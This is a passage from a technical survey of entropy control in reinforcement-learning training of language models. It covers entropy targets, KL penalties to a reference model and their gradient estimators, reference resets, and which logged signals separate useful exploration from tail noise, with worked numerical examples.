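Yang, Xu and colleagues report that the model wrote words such as "wait" and "alternatively" more often with their method than with GRPO, and they offer this as a sign that the entropy under their method is useful. The evidence is weak because, in their own example, the model uses such words while trying several approaches to a problem about the minima of a function, but then states the three values it needs without deriving them. It claims that the analysis is too complex to show and adds up the values to get its answer.

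### Choosing the target

A controller can find the coefficient that reaches a given target entropy, so the user chooses the target instead of the coefficient. This is an improvement because the target has a direct meaning, but there is no general rule for setting it.

Soft actor-critic's default entropy target for robots is the negative of the number of values the policy chooses at each step. The target can be negative because the entropy of continuous values can fall below zero. This default doesn't carry over to language models because token entropy is never negative.

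Jin and colleagues used the original model's entropy as the target. This suits a model that already has good alternatives to preserve, but some of its initial uncertainty may be about things that training should settle, such as how to format an answer. If the average entropy has to stay at 0.37 nats, the model must become more uncertain elsewhere as it becomes less uncertain about formatting.

Shen set a separate band for each model, with 0.15–0.24 nats for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 0.35–0.62 nats for the distilled R1 model. Yang, Xu and colleagues used 0.1 nats at a temperature of 0.6, 0.3 at 1.0, and 0.4 for their reasoning model. These numbers aren't interchangeable, because sampling temperature changes a model's entropy and Shen's values leave out part of the vocabulary.

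The best target also depends on what the model is for. Yang, Xu and colleagues trained with three targets for 2,000 steps each:

| Target (nats) | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57.4% | 72.5% |
| 0.2 | 56.3% | 74.9% |
| 0.3 | 56.0% | 75.5% |

With a higher target, the model's single answers were slightly worse, but it solved more problems when given many attempts. About three quarters of the 3-point gain in the last column comes from four extra AIME problems, so the trend is tentative.

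The entropy target may also need to change during the run. Verma concluded from his most stable run, which used clipping instead of a bonus, that entropy should decline in a controlled way rather than stay constant. Between steps 500 and 750 of that run, entropy drifted down while accuracy rose by 8.4 and 5.6 points on two question-answering tests. Each test had only about 36 questions, so those gains amount to three and two questions. Chen and colleagues apply the same idea in their oscillating schedule, which has a falling entropy ceiling.

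## The KL penalty to a reference model as an anchor

A KL penalty uses more information than a controller based only on average entropy, because it compares the policy with a reference model token by token. A reference model from before reinforcement learning gives tail tokens almost no probability, so the penalty can act as an anchor against entropy inflation. Its effectiveness depends mainly on the size of its coefficient β relative to any entropy bonus, and on how the trainer estimates the divergence. KL-Cov and Lp-Reg also use KL penalties, but they compare the policy with versions of itself.

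### The entropy bonus inside the penalty

At a single position, the penalty splits into two terms:

$$-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\beta\sum_v\pi_v\log\frac{\pi_v}{\pi_{\text{ref},v}}=\beta\,\mathcal{H}+\beta\sum_v\pi_v\log\pi_{\text{ref},v}.$$

The first term is an ordinary entropy bonus with coefficient β. The second penalizes the policy for each token, and the penalty is larger the less probable the token is under the reference model.

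Suppose the reference model gives 90% probability to one token, 9.9% to a second, and spreads the remaining 0.1% evenly over 150,000 tail tokens. The penalty is 0.11β for the first token, 2.3β for the second, and 18.8β for a tail token. A useful step to which the reference gives 0.01% would have a penalty of 9.2β, about half that of a noise token from the tail.

The two terms balance exactly when the policy equals the reference, where the penalty and its gradient are both zero. The penalty therefore has no effect at the start of training, when the policy still equals the reference. A separate entropy bonus will move the policy away from the reference until the penalty's gradient is large enough to offset the bonus's gradient.

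### Where the bonus and the anchor balance

With a separate bonus, the objective for a single token is

$$\sum_v\pi_v\big(R_v+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref},v}\big)+(\beta+\lambda)\,\mathcal{H}.$$

This has the same form as the earlier one-step problem, with $R_v+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref},v}$ in place of the reward and $\beta+\lambda$ in place of the coefficient. The best policy is again a softmax:

$$\pi_v\propto\pi_{\text{ref},v}^{\,\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\;e^{R_v/(\beta+\lambda)}.$$

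Without a bonus, the exponent on the reference is 1, and the policy departs from the reference only where the rewards differ. A bonus lowers the exponent, which flattens the reference much as a higher sampling temperature would. The table shows the result for the example above when every token earns the same reward.

| Bonus coefficient | First token | Second token | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=0$ | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
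| $\lambda=\beta/9$ | 87% | 12% | 0.6% |
| $\lambda=\beta/4$ | 82% | 14% | 3.9% |
| $\lambda=\beta/2$ | 56% | 13% | 32% |
| $\lambda=\beta$ | 7% | 2% | 91% |

When rewards are equal, only the ratio of the coefficients matters. The tail gets 91% of the probability whether both are 0.1 or both are 0.0001. Its share passes one half when $\lambda$ is about $0.6\beta$. A large vocabulary makes the problem much worse, as it does with an entropy bonus alone. If the 0.1% belonged to eight bad moves in a game, $\lambda=\beta$ would raise their share only to 6.6%.

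Rewards are also equal when every rollout in a group fails, which leaves only the bonus and the penalty to act on the policy. When noise tokens lower the reward, the sum of the two coefficients matters too. If both are 0.005 and each noise token lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, each one's weight shrinks by a factor of $e^{10}$, and the tail's share drops from 91% to 0.04%. This assumes that the reward, the bonus and the penalty all have the same weight per token.

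### Why a full response is harder to hold

The formula covers a single step, so it omits an effect that weakens the anchor over a long response. The reference model conditions on the same text as the policy, so a few noise tokens probably flatten its distribution too.

Suppose that in such a damaged passage the reference assigns 50% of its probability to the tail, with the two sensible tokens in the same proportions as before. At $\lambda=\beta/9$, the ratio that kept the tail to 0.6% in a clean passage, the optimal policy assigns 76% to the tail. The anchor can keep noise out of clean text, but it does little to help the policy recover once noise has appeared.

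This could partly explain why Qu and colleagues' entropy bonus exploded despite a KL penalty. Most of their groups had no reward gradient, so the ratio of the two coefficients would have mattered a great deal. But Qu and colleagues report neither coefficient, so we can't check whether the penalty was too weak.

### Estimating the divergence from sampled tokens

The exact divergence requires both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. GRPO uses only the token that the policy sampled. Let $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t)/\pi_\theta(o_t)$ be the sampled token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. The usual estimate, which Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, use for long training runs at the chip company NVIDIA, is

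$$\hat D=u-\log u-1.$$

If the tokens are sampled from the current policy, the average of this estimate equals the exact divergence, but it depends heavily on rare tokens. For example, if the tail's total probability is 0.1% under the reference and 1% under the policy, with every tail token's probability rising by the same factor, a sampled tail token contributes 1.40 and any other token about 0.00004. Tail tokens then account for over 99% of the measured divergence, though they make up only about 1% of the samples.

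An estimate of the KL divergence can have the right average but the wrong gradient. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which uses random rewards to study what language models can do, warns that differentiating a log-ratio on fixed sampled tokens doesn't generally give the gradient of the KL divergence. The simplest estimate, $-\log u$, also has the correct average, but its gradient is $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_t)$, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples. A trainer that differentiated this estimate directly would log sensible KL values, but the penalty would not, on average, pull the policy toward the reference model.

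GRPO's estimate does better. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, write its gradient as $(1-u)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_t)$. Averaging this over the policy's samples gives

$$\sum_v(\pi_v-\pi_{\text{ref},v})\nabla\log\pi_v=-\sum_v\pi_{\text{ref},v}\nabla\log\pi_v=\nabla D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

This is the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction, which mainly penalises the policy for giving too little probability to tokens that are likely under the reference. It contains no entropy bonus and penalises noise much less. A sampled token that has become ten times as likely as under the reference gets a downward push of 0.9β, and one that has become a million times as likely gets barely more, because $1-u$ can't exceed 1.

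The upward push has no such limit. If a token's probability has fallen from 10% to 0.1%, $u$ is 100 and the push is 99β whenever the policy samples that token. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe the penalty as mainly a floor under probabilities that training has reduced. A floor is useful against entropy collapse, but countering inflation requires a ceiling on the probabilities that training has raised.

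The next table repeats the equal-reward example with the gradient GRPO actually follows. The last column gives the optimum of λ times entropy minus β times the reversed divergence.

| Bonus coefficient | Tail with the exact gradient | Tail with GRPO's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=\beta/100$ | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| $\lambda=\beta/20$ | 0.24% | 0.6% |
| $\lambda=\beta/9$ | 0.6% | 28% |
| $\lambda=\beta/4$ | 3.9% | 64% |
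| $\lambda=\beta$ | 91% | 89% |

With GRPO's gradient, the bonus must be about β/20, not β/9, to keep the tail near 0.6%. A ratio that looks safe in the first calculation can therefore be too high in a real trainer.

These figures also assume unlimited samples. In practice the penalty, like the reward, is measured directly only on tokens that the policy samples. A batch of a million tokens with 0.1% noise contains about 1,000 noise tokens, which cover under 1% of the tail.

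The trainer could restore the exact gradient, at least on average, either by computing the divergence over the full vocabulary, which takes more memory, or by subtracting $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the token's advantage and treating that amount as a constant. With the subtraction, a noise token's advantage would fall by 2.3β if the token had become ten times as likely as under the reference model, and by 13.8β if it had become a million times as likely. Either method still needs fresh rollouts or a correction for old ones if it estimates from samples.

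### The case for dropping the penalty

Many recent recipes omit the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025) makes the standard argument that the penalty suits reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tries to improve a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started. The penalty is unnecessary when a model is learning to write long chains of reasoning, because the model may have to move much further.

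*UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, follows DAPO in dropping the KL penalty. *QwenLong-L1* (2025), which trains models to reason over long documents, drops it to encourage exploration. Zhou and colleagues also drop it to encourage exploration, and to reduce overhead, since the trainer no longer has to run a reference model. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) omits it on the grounds that it is often negligible or even counterproductive for reasoning.

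Cui and colleagues found that a KL penalty to the reference model kept entropy stable but made accuracy worse. Their runs had no entropy bonus, so they tested the penalty as a remedy for entropy collapse rather than entropy inflation. The result suggests that the penalty preserved entropy by preventing the model from learning.

DAPO's argument against the KL penalty is weaker for a trainer that adds an entropy bonus. A reasoning model needs to change, but some changes can be harmful, and the bonus steadily pushes probability towards the tail, which DAPO's objective doesn't do. Jiang and colleagues' run, which exploded at $\lambda=0.005$, had a bonus and no KL anchor.

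### The case for keeping it

Liu, Diao and colleagues argue that dropping the penalty makes sense mostly for base models, which haven't yet learned to reason at length. They started from a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which could already write coherent chains of reasoning that further training could degrade. They set β to 0.0001 and combined the penalty with a clip-higher margin of 0.4 and a sampling temperature of 1.2.

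They compared plain GRPO with three remedies for entropy collapse: the KL penalty, DAPO's clip-higher, and an adaptive entropy bonus. All three slowed the collapse somewhat. They found the adaptive bonus the most flexible but disliked having to calibrate its target, so they used the KL penalty with clip-higher for the main run. They report only training curves for the comparison, not benchmark scores for each remedy, so it doesn't show what the penalty contributed to the model's final accuracy.

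The visible effect of so small a penalty is surprising. With β at 0.0001 and no bonus, a difference of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of success multiplies the odds between two tokens by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, at the one-step optimum. The anchor therefore can't preserve a choice that matters even slightly to the reward, but it could preserve choices that hardly matter, such as which filler word to use, because the reward-driven updates to those mostly cancel. This would maintain entropy without much useful variety, though the comparison didn't measure which tokens the entropy came from.

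The NVIDIA run is also weak evidence of how well the anchor would hold against an entropy bonus, because the final recipe had no bonus. With a fairly ordinary λ of 0.001, ten times the run's β, the optimum in the equal-reward example would put more than 99.9% of the probability in the tail.

### Resetting the reference

A fixed reference becomes a worse description of a good policy as training goes on. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), standard training stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence from the reference dominates the objective. ProRL (2025), a method from NVIDIA, keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy. It also clears the optimiser's running averages of past gradients.

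*Scaling Up RL* describes how this worked over eight consecutive runs. Towards the end of the first, validation scores became unstable and dropped sharply on Codeforces programming problems. The team reset the reference and the optimiser, kept the other settings the same, and the scores began to improve again. They reset again later, usually when progress had levelled off or validation scores had fallen, and sometimes also changed the data, the reward or the number of rollouts. The first reset is therefore the clearest evidence, but even its benefit might have come from resetting the optimiser, because they didn't test that separately from resetting the reference.

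The explanation that the penalty comes to dominate is also doubtful at this β. Advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so the reward part of the loss can be close to zero while its gradient is large. A KL term can then make up most of the loss without controlling the updates. When a token has become more likely than under the reference, the KL term contributes a coefficient of at most 0.0001 to GRPO's gradient, compared with advantages that are often around 1. To match an advantage of 1, a sampled token would have to be about 10,000 times less likely than under the reference. Measuring the two gradients would show whether the penalty dominates, but *Scaling Up RL* doesn't report their sizes.

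Petrenko and colleagues list another compromise, ignoring the penalty for some tokens. This also lets the policy change where necessary, while keeping the original reference for the other tokens.

Resets are riskier with an entropy bonus, because each one builds the noise the policy has already gained into the reference. In the example with $\lambda=\beta/9$ and equal rewards, the exact penalty holds the tail at 0.6%. If the trainer then makes that policy the new reference and trains to the new optimum, the tail rises to 3.2%. A second reset raises it to 13% and a third to 36%, even though the ratio of the coefficients stays the same. The logged divergence would show little of this growth, since it returns to zero at every reset. A trainer can guard against this by also measuring divergence from the original model, and by choosing as the new reference a copy of the policy from before its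 validation scores fell.

### What the anchor costs

A KL penalty strong enough to suppress noise can also suppress improvements. Suppose the reference model takes a useful step 0.1% of the time, and the step raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points. With no entropy bonus and β at 0.04, the value *DeepSeekMath* used, the one-step optimum takes the step only 1.2% of the time. With β at 0.01, it does so about 96% of the time. Lowering the bonus therefore sacrifices less improvement than raising the penalty to reach the same safe ratio between the two.

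As with an entropy bonus, the effect also depends on whether the trainer sums or averages the penalty over a response. A new method that requires 50 tokens that each have 1% probability under the reference adds about 230 nats. At β = 0.04, the penalty would be 9.2 if summed, far more than the reward for a correct answer, but only 0.009 if averaged over 1,000 tokens.

The anchor doesn't always raise entropy, even though it contains an entropy bonus. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses different KL coefficients for different kinds of token, and in its analysis the penalty raises entropy and counteracts collapse. This holds when the policy is more certain than the reference. But if the reference puts 99% on one token and the policy has learned an even choice between two good ones, the penalty pushes the policy back towards 99%, and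 entropy falls from 0.69 nats towards 0.056. This pull towards the reference makes the anchor useful against noise, but it also lowers the probability of good alternatives the policy has newly learned.

The exact penalty also only weakly discourages concentration. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two tokens, a policy that always picks the same one incurs a penalty of only 0.69β per token. At β = 0.0001, that is 0.00007, which almost any difference in reward would outweigh. If the trainer resets the reference after entropy has collapsed, the penalty will discourage the policy from recovering the lost alternatives.

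## Telling useful entropy from noise in a long training run

Whatever method is used to control entropy, researchers still need to check whether a run's entropy is useful or just noise. The only entropy measure in most logs is the average over tokens, which can't distinguish the two because both raise it. Researchers often treat a higher average as more exploration anyway. For example, *λ-GRPO* (2025) reports higher average entropy than DAPO and treats this as a sign of more diverse responses and more stable training. That may be true of its runs, but the higher average isn't enough to establish it.

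### Four kinds of uncertainty

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, split the entropy of whole responses into parts. Let $p$ be the chance that the policy answers a prompt correctly. If every correct answer comes from valid reasoning, the split is

$$\mathcal{H}(Y)=h(p)+(1-p)\,\mathcal{H}(Y\mid\text{wrong})+p\,\mathcal{H}(Z\mid\text{right})+p\,\mathcal{H}(Y\mid Z,\text{right}),$$

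where $Y$ is the response, $Z$ is the strategy it uses, and $h(p)$ is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. In order, the terms measure uncertainty about success, the spread among failures, the spread across distinct correct strategies, and differences in wording within one strategy. The equation is exact as long as the text of a response determines both its reward and its strategy. The full version has two more terms, for responses that reach the right answer by invalid reasoning.

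Suppose a policy has eight equally likely responses to a question. Four are wrong. The other four are right and use two strategies, each in two wordings. Training could change this policy in several ways:

- **It removes the failures.** The four right responses remain, with a probability of 25% each.
- **It loses a strategy.** Two right responses that share a strategy and two wrong ones remain, at 25% each.
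- **It adds noise.** The four right responses now compete with 36 different wrong ones, and each of the 40 has a probability of 2.5%.

| Policy | Total (nats) | Success or failure | Among failures | Across strategies | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.08 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Failures removed | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Strategy lost | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
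| Noise added | 3.69 | 0.33 | 3.23 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The policy that stops failing and the policy that loses a strategy have the same total entropy, although the first is always right and the second is right half the time. The noisy policy has the highest total entropy, nearly all of it from variation among failures.

Yu and colleagues also exponentiate $\mathcal{H}(Z\mid\text{right})$ to get an effective number of correct strategies, and divide it by the number before training to get the share retained. In the example, the policy that lost a strategy retains 50%, while the noisy policy retains 100% even though it is right only 10% of the time. Retention can therefore reveal a collapse but miss inflation.

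Whole-response entropy is hard to estimate for long responses. The token entropy that trainers log has a simpler split:

$$\mathcal{H}_{\text{tok}}=p\,\mathcal{H}_{\text{tok}}^{\text{right}}+(1-p)\,\mathcal{H}_{\text{tok}}^{\text{wrong}}.$$

Suppose correct responses average 0.3 nats of entropy per token and incorrect ones average 0.6. If accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, the logged average falls from 0.45 to 0.36 nats, even though the average within each group hasn't changed.

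### Six methods at two model sizes

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 8,000 problems, running each of six methods once per model size. Four were GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. The other two were EP-GRPO, which adjusts advantages according to entropy, and GTPO, which limits how much entropy can grow when training punishes confident responses. The table gives the 7B results, with accuracy measured on greedy answers, in which the model always picks its most probable token.

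| Method | Average on five benchmarks | MATH500 | MATH500 pass@64 | Strategies retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.5% | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 31.7% | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 33.4% | 77.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| Clip-Cov, before it failed | 28.6% | 72.8% | – | 93.5% |
| KL-Cov | 35.7% | 68.6% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 31.0% | 73.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 31.4% | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

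The methods' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training but finished only 0.8 points below GRPO on MATH500. On the 3B model, Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy despite ending with one of the lowest entropies.

Some of this disorder is probably due to chance. KL-Cov has the best average at 7B, but it solved 43 fewer MATH500 problems than DAPO. Its lead comes from much smaller benchmarks, such as the AIME sets, where one problem is worth 3.3 points. With one run per method, this noise could easily hide a real relationship between entropy and accuracy.

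Near-zero entropy was still a warning sign of lost variety. GTPO, whose entropy was near zero, had the lowest pass@64 and the lowest strategy retention at both model sizes. Methods that retained more strategies tended to have higher pass@64, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across six methods at 3B and 1.00 across five at 7B. Yu and colleagues call this result exploratory, which is appropriate given how few methods were compared.

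The study also checked the covariance rule for entropy collapse, which predicted the direction of the entropy change between successive checkpoints in 42 of 44 cases. In failed responses, the top 1% of tokens accounted for 70–93% of the covariance that lowers entropy, compared with 5–13% in successful ones. These ranges exclude GTPO, where ties put more than half of the failed responses' tokens in the top group. This fits the earlier calculation that Clip-Cov and KL-Cov act mostly on rare tokens in failed rollouts.

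None of the six methods was GRPO with an ordinary entropy bonus, so the study doesn't directly test how to recognise the noise that a bonus creates. It also used models from only one family.

### Entropy in right and wrong answers

Token entropy was higher in failed than in successful responses for all 12 trained models. Differences in prompt difficulty could have caused this, so Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison on prompts with at least eight responses of each kind, which left 40 to 57 prompts per model. Failed responses still had higher entropy for all 12 models, and the confidence interval excluded equality for all but the two GTPO models.

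*REWIND* (2026), a paper on repairing a model's reasoning as it answers, found the same pattern. Wrong responses had higher average entropy than right ones on 88% of the questions it compared, and the difference was at least 70% on 56% of them.

Entropy is too weak a signal to show whether a single response is wrong. In *EDGE-GRPO* (2025), about half of the wrong responses had below-average entropy, and nearly a third of the right ones had above-average entropy. If a batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong responses, a response with above-average entropy would be wrong only about 60% of the time.

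An entropy gap between right and wrong responses is therefore normal and doesn't by itself indicate noise. A change in the gap is more informative, but it can have several causes. If noise tokens ruin answers, entropy should rise fastest in failed responses and widen the gap, while overconfidence can narrow it. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO reduced the difference in average probability between right and wrong responses for both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and their Qwen model.

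### Two runs that stopped learning

The 7B Clip-Cov run failed late in training. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, its MATH500 accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% and stayed near zero. Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share of responses with a boxed final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. The results table gives 72.8% accuracy for the step-3,600 checkpoint, not 60.8%, so the two figures may come from different evaluations.

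Yu and colleagues report that most updates around the failure had no reward differences to learn from and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on. They suggest that the run was stuck in the state where nearly every rollout fails. Response length and missing answers clearly showed that the run was broken, but not why. A response that never reaches an answer could be gibberish, with high entropy, or it could repeat one phrase with near certainty, so someone would have to read a few samples to tell which.

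Groups can also lose their reward differences when their responses become too similar. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model went through five rounds of training, each starting from the previous round's checkpoint. In the fifth, all four rollouts in a group became nearly identical. The policy loss fell to exactly 0, and the size of the gradient dropped from about 0.15 to 0.003.

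The KL divergence was misleading about this failure. It peaked at 0.742, then fell to 0.055, the lowest final value of any round. The final values had already fallen from 0.310 to 0.066 across the stable rounds, because each value reflected only the drift since the start of its round. The divergence from the original model would have included the drift from earlier rounds.

Logs should count all-right and all-wrong groups separately, since an increase in all-right groups can mean that the policy has learned the problems. For all-wrong groups, *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) provides a useful warning level, which for groups of eight is a success rate of 8.3%. At that rate, half of the groups contain no correct answer. The Qwen checkpoint with the most supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers before reinforcement learning) started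 above this level and fell below it early in GRPO training. The paper recommends monitoring entropy both before training and from the first steps.

### Measuring the tail

The most direct way to look for noise is to measure how much probability the policy gives to implausible tokens. The size of the policy's own top-p set is a useful sign of this, since it can jump from a few tokens to more than 100,000 when noise enters. Logging the probability outside the set doesn't work, because a set that holds at least 95% of the probability can never leave more than 5% outside, even if the policy is uniform.

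A better measure uses the reference model's top-p set. If that set contains three tokens at a position, the trainer can add up the probability the current policy gives them and log the remainder. A trainer with a KL penalty already runs the reference model, so this adds little computation if the trainer keeps the full distributions. The remainder also includes good tokens that the policy has newly learned, so an increase is a reason to check which tokens gained probability.

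It also helps to measure tail probability on a fixed set of clean text, since noise earlier in a response can flatten the reference model's predictions too. Verma tracks the KL divergence on a fixed batch of neutral text every 25 to 50 steps, and the same batch could be used for tail probability. He estimates that his complete set of internal measurements takes about 9% of a run.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, calculate something similar for a different purpose. They train only on tokens with at least $e^{-13}$, or 0.00023%, of the top token's probability. One minus the total probability of those tokens measures the extreme tail, but it would make a poor alarm. With one sensible token and an even tail of 150,000 others, every tail token passes the threshold once the tail has about 25% of the probability, and the measured tail drops to zero. The 2% threshold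 in Lp-Reg avoids this problem until the distribution is almost completely flat.

Comparing full entropy with the entropy of the plausible tokens gives similar information. In the earlier example with two equally likely sensible tokens, a 5% leak into the tail raises full entropy from 0.69 to 1.45 nats, while the entropy of the plausible tokens stays at 0.69. Adding a third, equally likely sensible token would raise both entropies to 1.10. A growing difference between the two therefore suggests that probability is leaking into the tail. None of these studies tested either measure as an alarm for inflation.

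**Entropy at individual positions.** Average entropy can also fall while a few positions become extremely uncertain. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that reasons about images. Between steps 140 and 220 of its training, reward rose and average entropy fell, but positions with an entropy above 6.8 became more common. If the unit is nats, 6.8 corresponds to about 900 equally likely options. The report suggests that more exploration or harder examples may be the cause. Entropy this high could also be an early sign of noise, but the model was still improving, so a small rise in such positions isn't proof of failure. Logging the share of positions above a high threshold would at least make the rise visible. If that share grew from 0.01% to 0.1%, and those positions averaged 8 nats, the overall average would rise by only about 0.007 nats.

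Many trainers use one program to generate rollouts and another to compute gradients, and the two give slightly different probabilities for the same token. Li and colleagues prove that the possible error in a token's log-probability is roughly proportional to $1-\pi_v$, where $\pi_v$ is the token's probability, so it is largest for rare tokens. They also show that when the rollout program samples a tail token, it has probably overestimated that token's probability. Noise that makes tail tokens more likely to be sampled could therefore increase the mismatch.

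But the mismatch can also grow while entropy is falling, so it isn't specific to inflation. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, observed this in a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. They measured the mismatch as the standard deviation of the ratio between the two probabilities. Correcting for it in the objective slowed both its growth and the fall in entropy, and improved validation scores.

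### How top-p sampling hides noise

Yu and colleagues sampled their training rollouts with top-p set to 0.95, which can hide a policy's noise. If the policy gives 96% probability to one sensible token at each position and spreads the other 4% over a tail of noise, top-p sampling always picks the sensible token, so no noise appears in the rollouts. With unrestricted sampling, about 98% of 100-token passages would contain noise.

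If the tail grows to 6%, some tail tokens enter the set, and noise appears about once every 95 tokens. Someone reading the rollouts would see a sudden breakdown, even though the underlying distribution had changed only slightly.

Top-p sampling also stops the reward from correcting the noise directly, because the excluded tokens never appear in a rollout. An ordinary entropy bonus still acts on those tokens. The studies here don't test how much this matters.

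*Stale but Stable* (2026) describes two ways to make the rollouts match the distribution that the trainer evaluates. The trainer can apply the same top-p restriction when it computes probabilities, or the rollouts can use a temperature of 1 with no restriction. The paper's experiments use unrestricted sampling, which is also better for monitoring because entropy calculated from restricted probabilities would leave out the tail. In the example with 4% in the tail, full entropy is 0.64 nats, but restricted entropy is zero.

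Greedy evaluation also hides tail noise, since it never picks a tail token while a sensible one is more probable. In the earlier example of 1,000-token responses, a 0.1% chance of noise at each token reduced accuracy from 50% to 18%, but greedy responses would contain no noise. A trainer can check for tail noise by evaluating some prompts with both greedy decoding and unrestricted sampling. If accuracy falls under unrestricted sampling but holds under greedy decoding, tail noise is a likely cause.

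### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's responses differ in meaning, so rewording a solution doesn't change it. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* computes it for each training problem:

1. Sample several responses from the policy.
2. Put responses with the same final answer into one cluster.
3. Add up the probabilities of the responses in each cluster and rescale the totals to sum to 1.
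4. Calculate the entropy of the resulting distribution over clusters.

The paper uses this measure before training to order the problems from low to high semantic entropy, so that the model starts with questions to which it gives mostly consistent answers. It doesn't use the measure to monitor the policy during training.

Semantic entropy would have a serious gap as a monitor, because all correct answers to a mathematics question fall into the same cluster. If training removed one of two correct strategies and changed nothing else, semantic entropy would stay the same. Detecting that loss requires clusters that represent strategies, as they do in Yu and colleagues' method.

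Responses without an answer also make semantic entropy hard to interpret. In the earlier example with 36 noisy failures, semantic entropy is 3.55 nats if each failure gives a different wrong answer, but only 0.33 nats if none gives an answer and all are grouped in one cluster. A model that writes only gibberish could then have zero semantic entropy, as if its answers were perfectly consistent, so a log should include missing answers as a separate measure.

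The probability weights can also distort the estimate for long responses. If two sampled responses have log-probabilities of −290 and −300, the first gets about 22,000 times the weight of the second, so its answer dominates the estimate. Counting the responses in each cluster avoids this and still accounts for probability, because sampling already favours probable responses.

*DyJR* (2026) tests variety in a more controlled way, on turning questions into database queries. It constructs several families of solutions and gives each a recognisable prefix, which makes it possible to count the families that appear in 32 samples. This works only when the researchers know the strategies in advance. In a separate test, adding an ordinary entropy bonus to GRPO left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 29.7% compared with 29.8% without it.

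### Productive and wasted entropy

Verma classifies entropy by what happens to validation scores (chapter 75). He describes four patterns:

| Pattern | Entropy | Validation | His advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive fork entropy | Stays up at forking tokens | Improves | Continue |
| Productive compression | Falls | Improves, and rollout scores still vary | Continue until validation levels off |
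| Wasted compression | Falls | Levels off or drops, and rollout scores stop varying | Stop or reset |
| Sprayed entropy | Rises everywhere | Doesn't move | Aim exploration at forking tokens |

He drew the distinction between the two kinds of compression from his own training runs. Entropy in some of his mixture-of-experts runs fell to between 0.05 and 0.08 nats, and he first called this drop wasted. He changed his mind because validation was still improving in one of them, which was the best run in its comparison. A rule that stopped training at a minimum entropy would have ended that run.

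His approach is sensible for deciding whether to continue a run, but it can't always identify noise. He defines productive entropy by its result, so a run that is learning quickly could count as productive even while its tail is growing. Validating with greedy decoding would make this more likely. The four patterns don't include a runaway explosion, in which entropy rises and validation falls. They come from one practitioner's runs, so the advice is a rule of thumb.

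A reported entropy "explosion" doesn't necessarily mean that the model is producing mostly gibberish. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* reports that entropy exploded with an ordinary entropy bonus. But the 1.5B checkpoint it evaluated from that run had an average accuracy of 40.8%, compared with 34.9% for plain GRPO, and a higher average pass@k.

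### What to log

A fixed set of prompts makes these measurements comparable over time, because the training data may become easier or harder during a run. Yu and colleagues used 200 prompts and sampled responses before training and at four later points. The table lists the signals and the evidence for each. "Proposed" means the signal follows from the arithmetic, but the studies discussed here haven't tested it as a way to detect inflation.

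| Signal | What it helps to distinguish | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability outside the reference model's top-p set | Tail noise from familiar alternatives | Proposed |
| Full entropy minus plausible-token entropy | Tail noise from sensible alternatives | Proposed |
| Share of positions with very high entropy | A few uncertain positions from general flattening | Seen in Jiang and colleagues' exploded model, but also in Skywork-R1V3's improving run |
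| Entropy of right and wrong responses | Fewer errors from greater certainty | Measured in 12 trained models, but not tested as a noise alarm |
| Average accuracy and pass@k | Better single answers from lost variety | Tested in many studies of collapse |
| Effective number of correct strategies | Lost strategies from standardised wording | Exploratory link with pass@64 |
| Groups that are all right or all wrong | Solved problems from a lost reward signal | Lost reward differences seen in two failed runs |
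| Length and missing answers | Complete responses from broken ones | Seen in the failed Clip-Cov run |
| KL divergence from the original model | Total drift from drift since the last reset | One run shows how resets can mislead |
| Unrestricted minus greedy accuracy | Tail noise from a general loss of ability | Proposed |
| Samples of text | Gibberish from repetition | Jiang and colleagues found gibberish this way |

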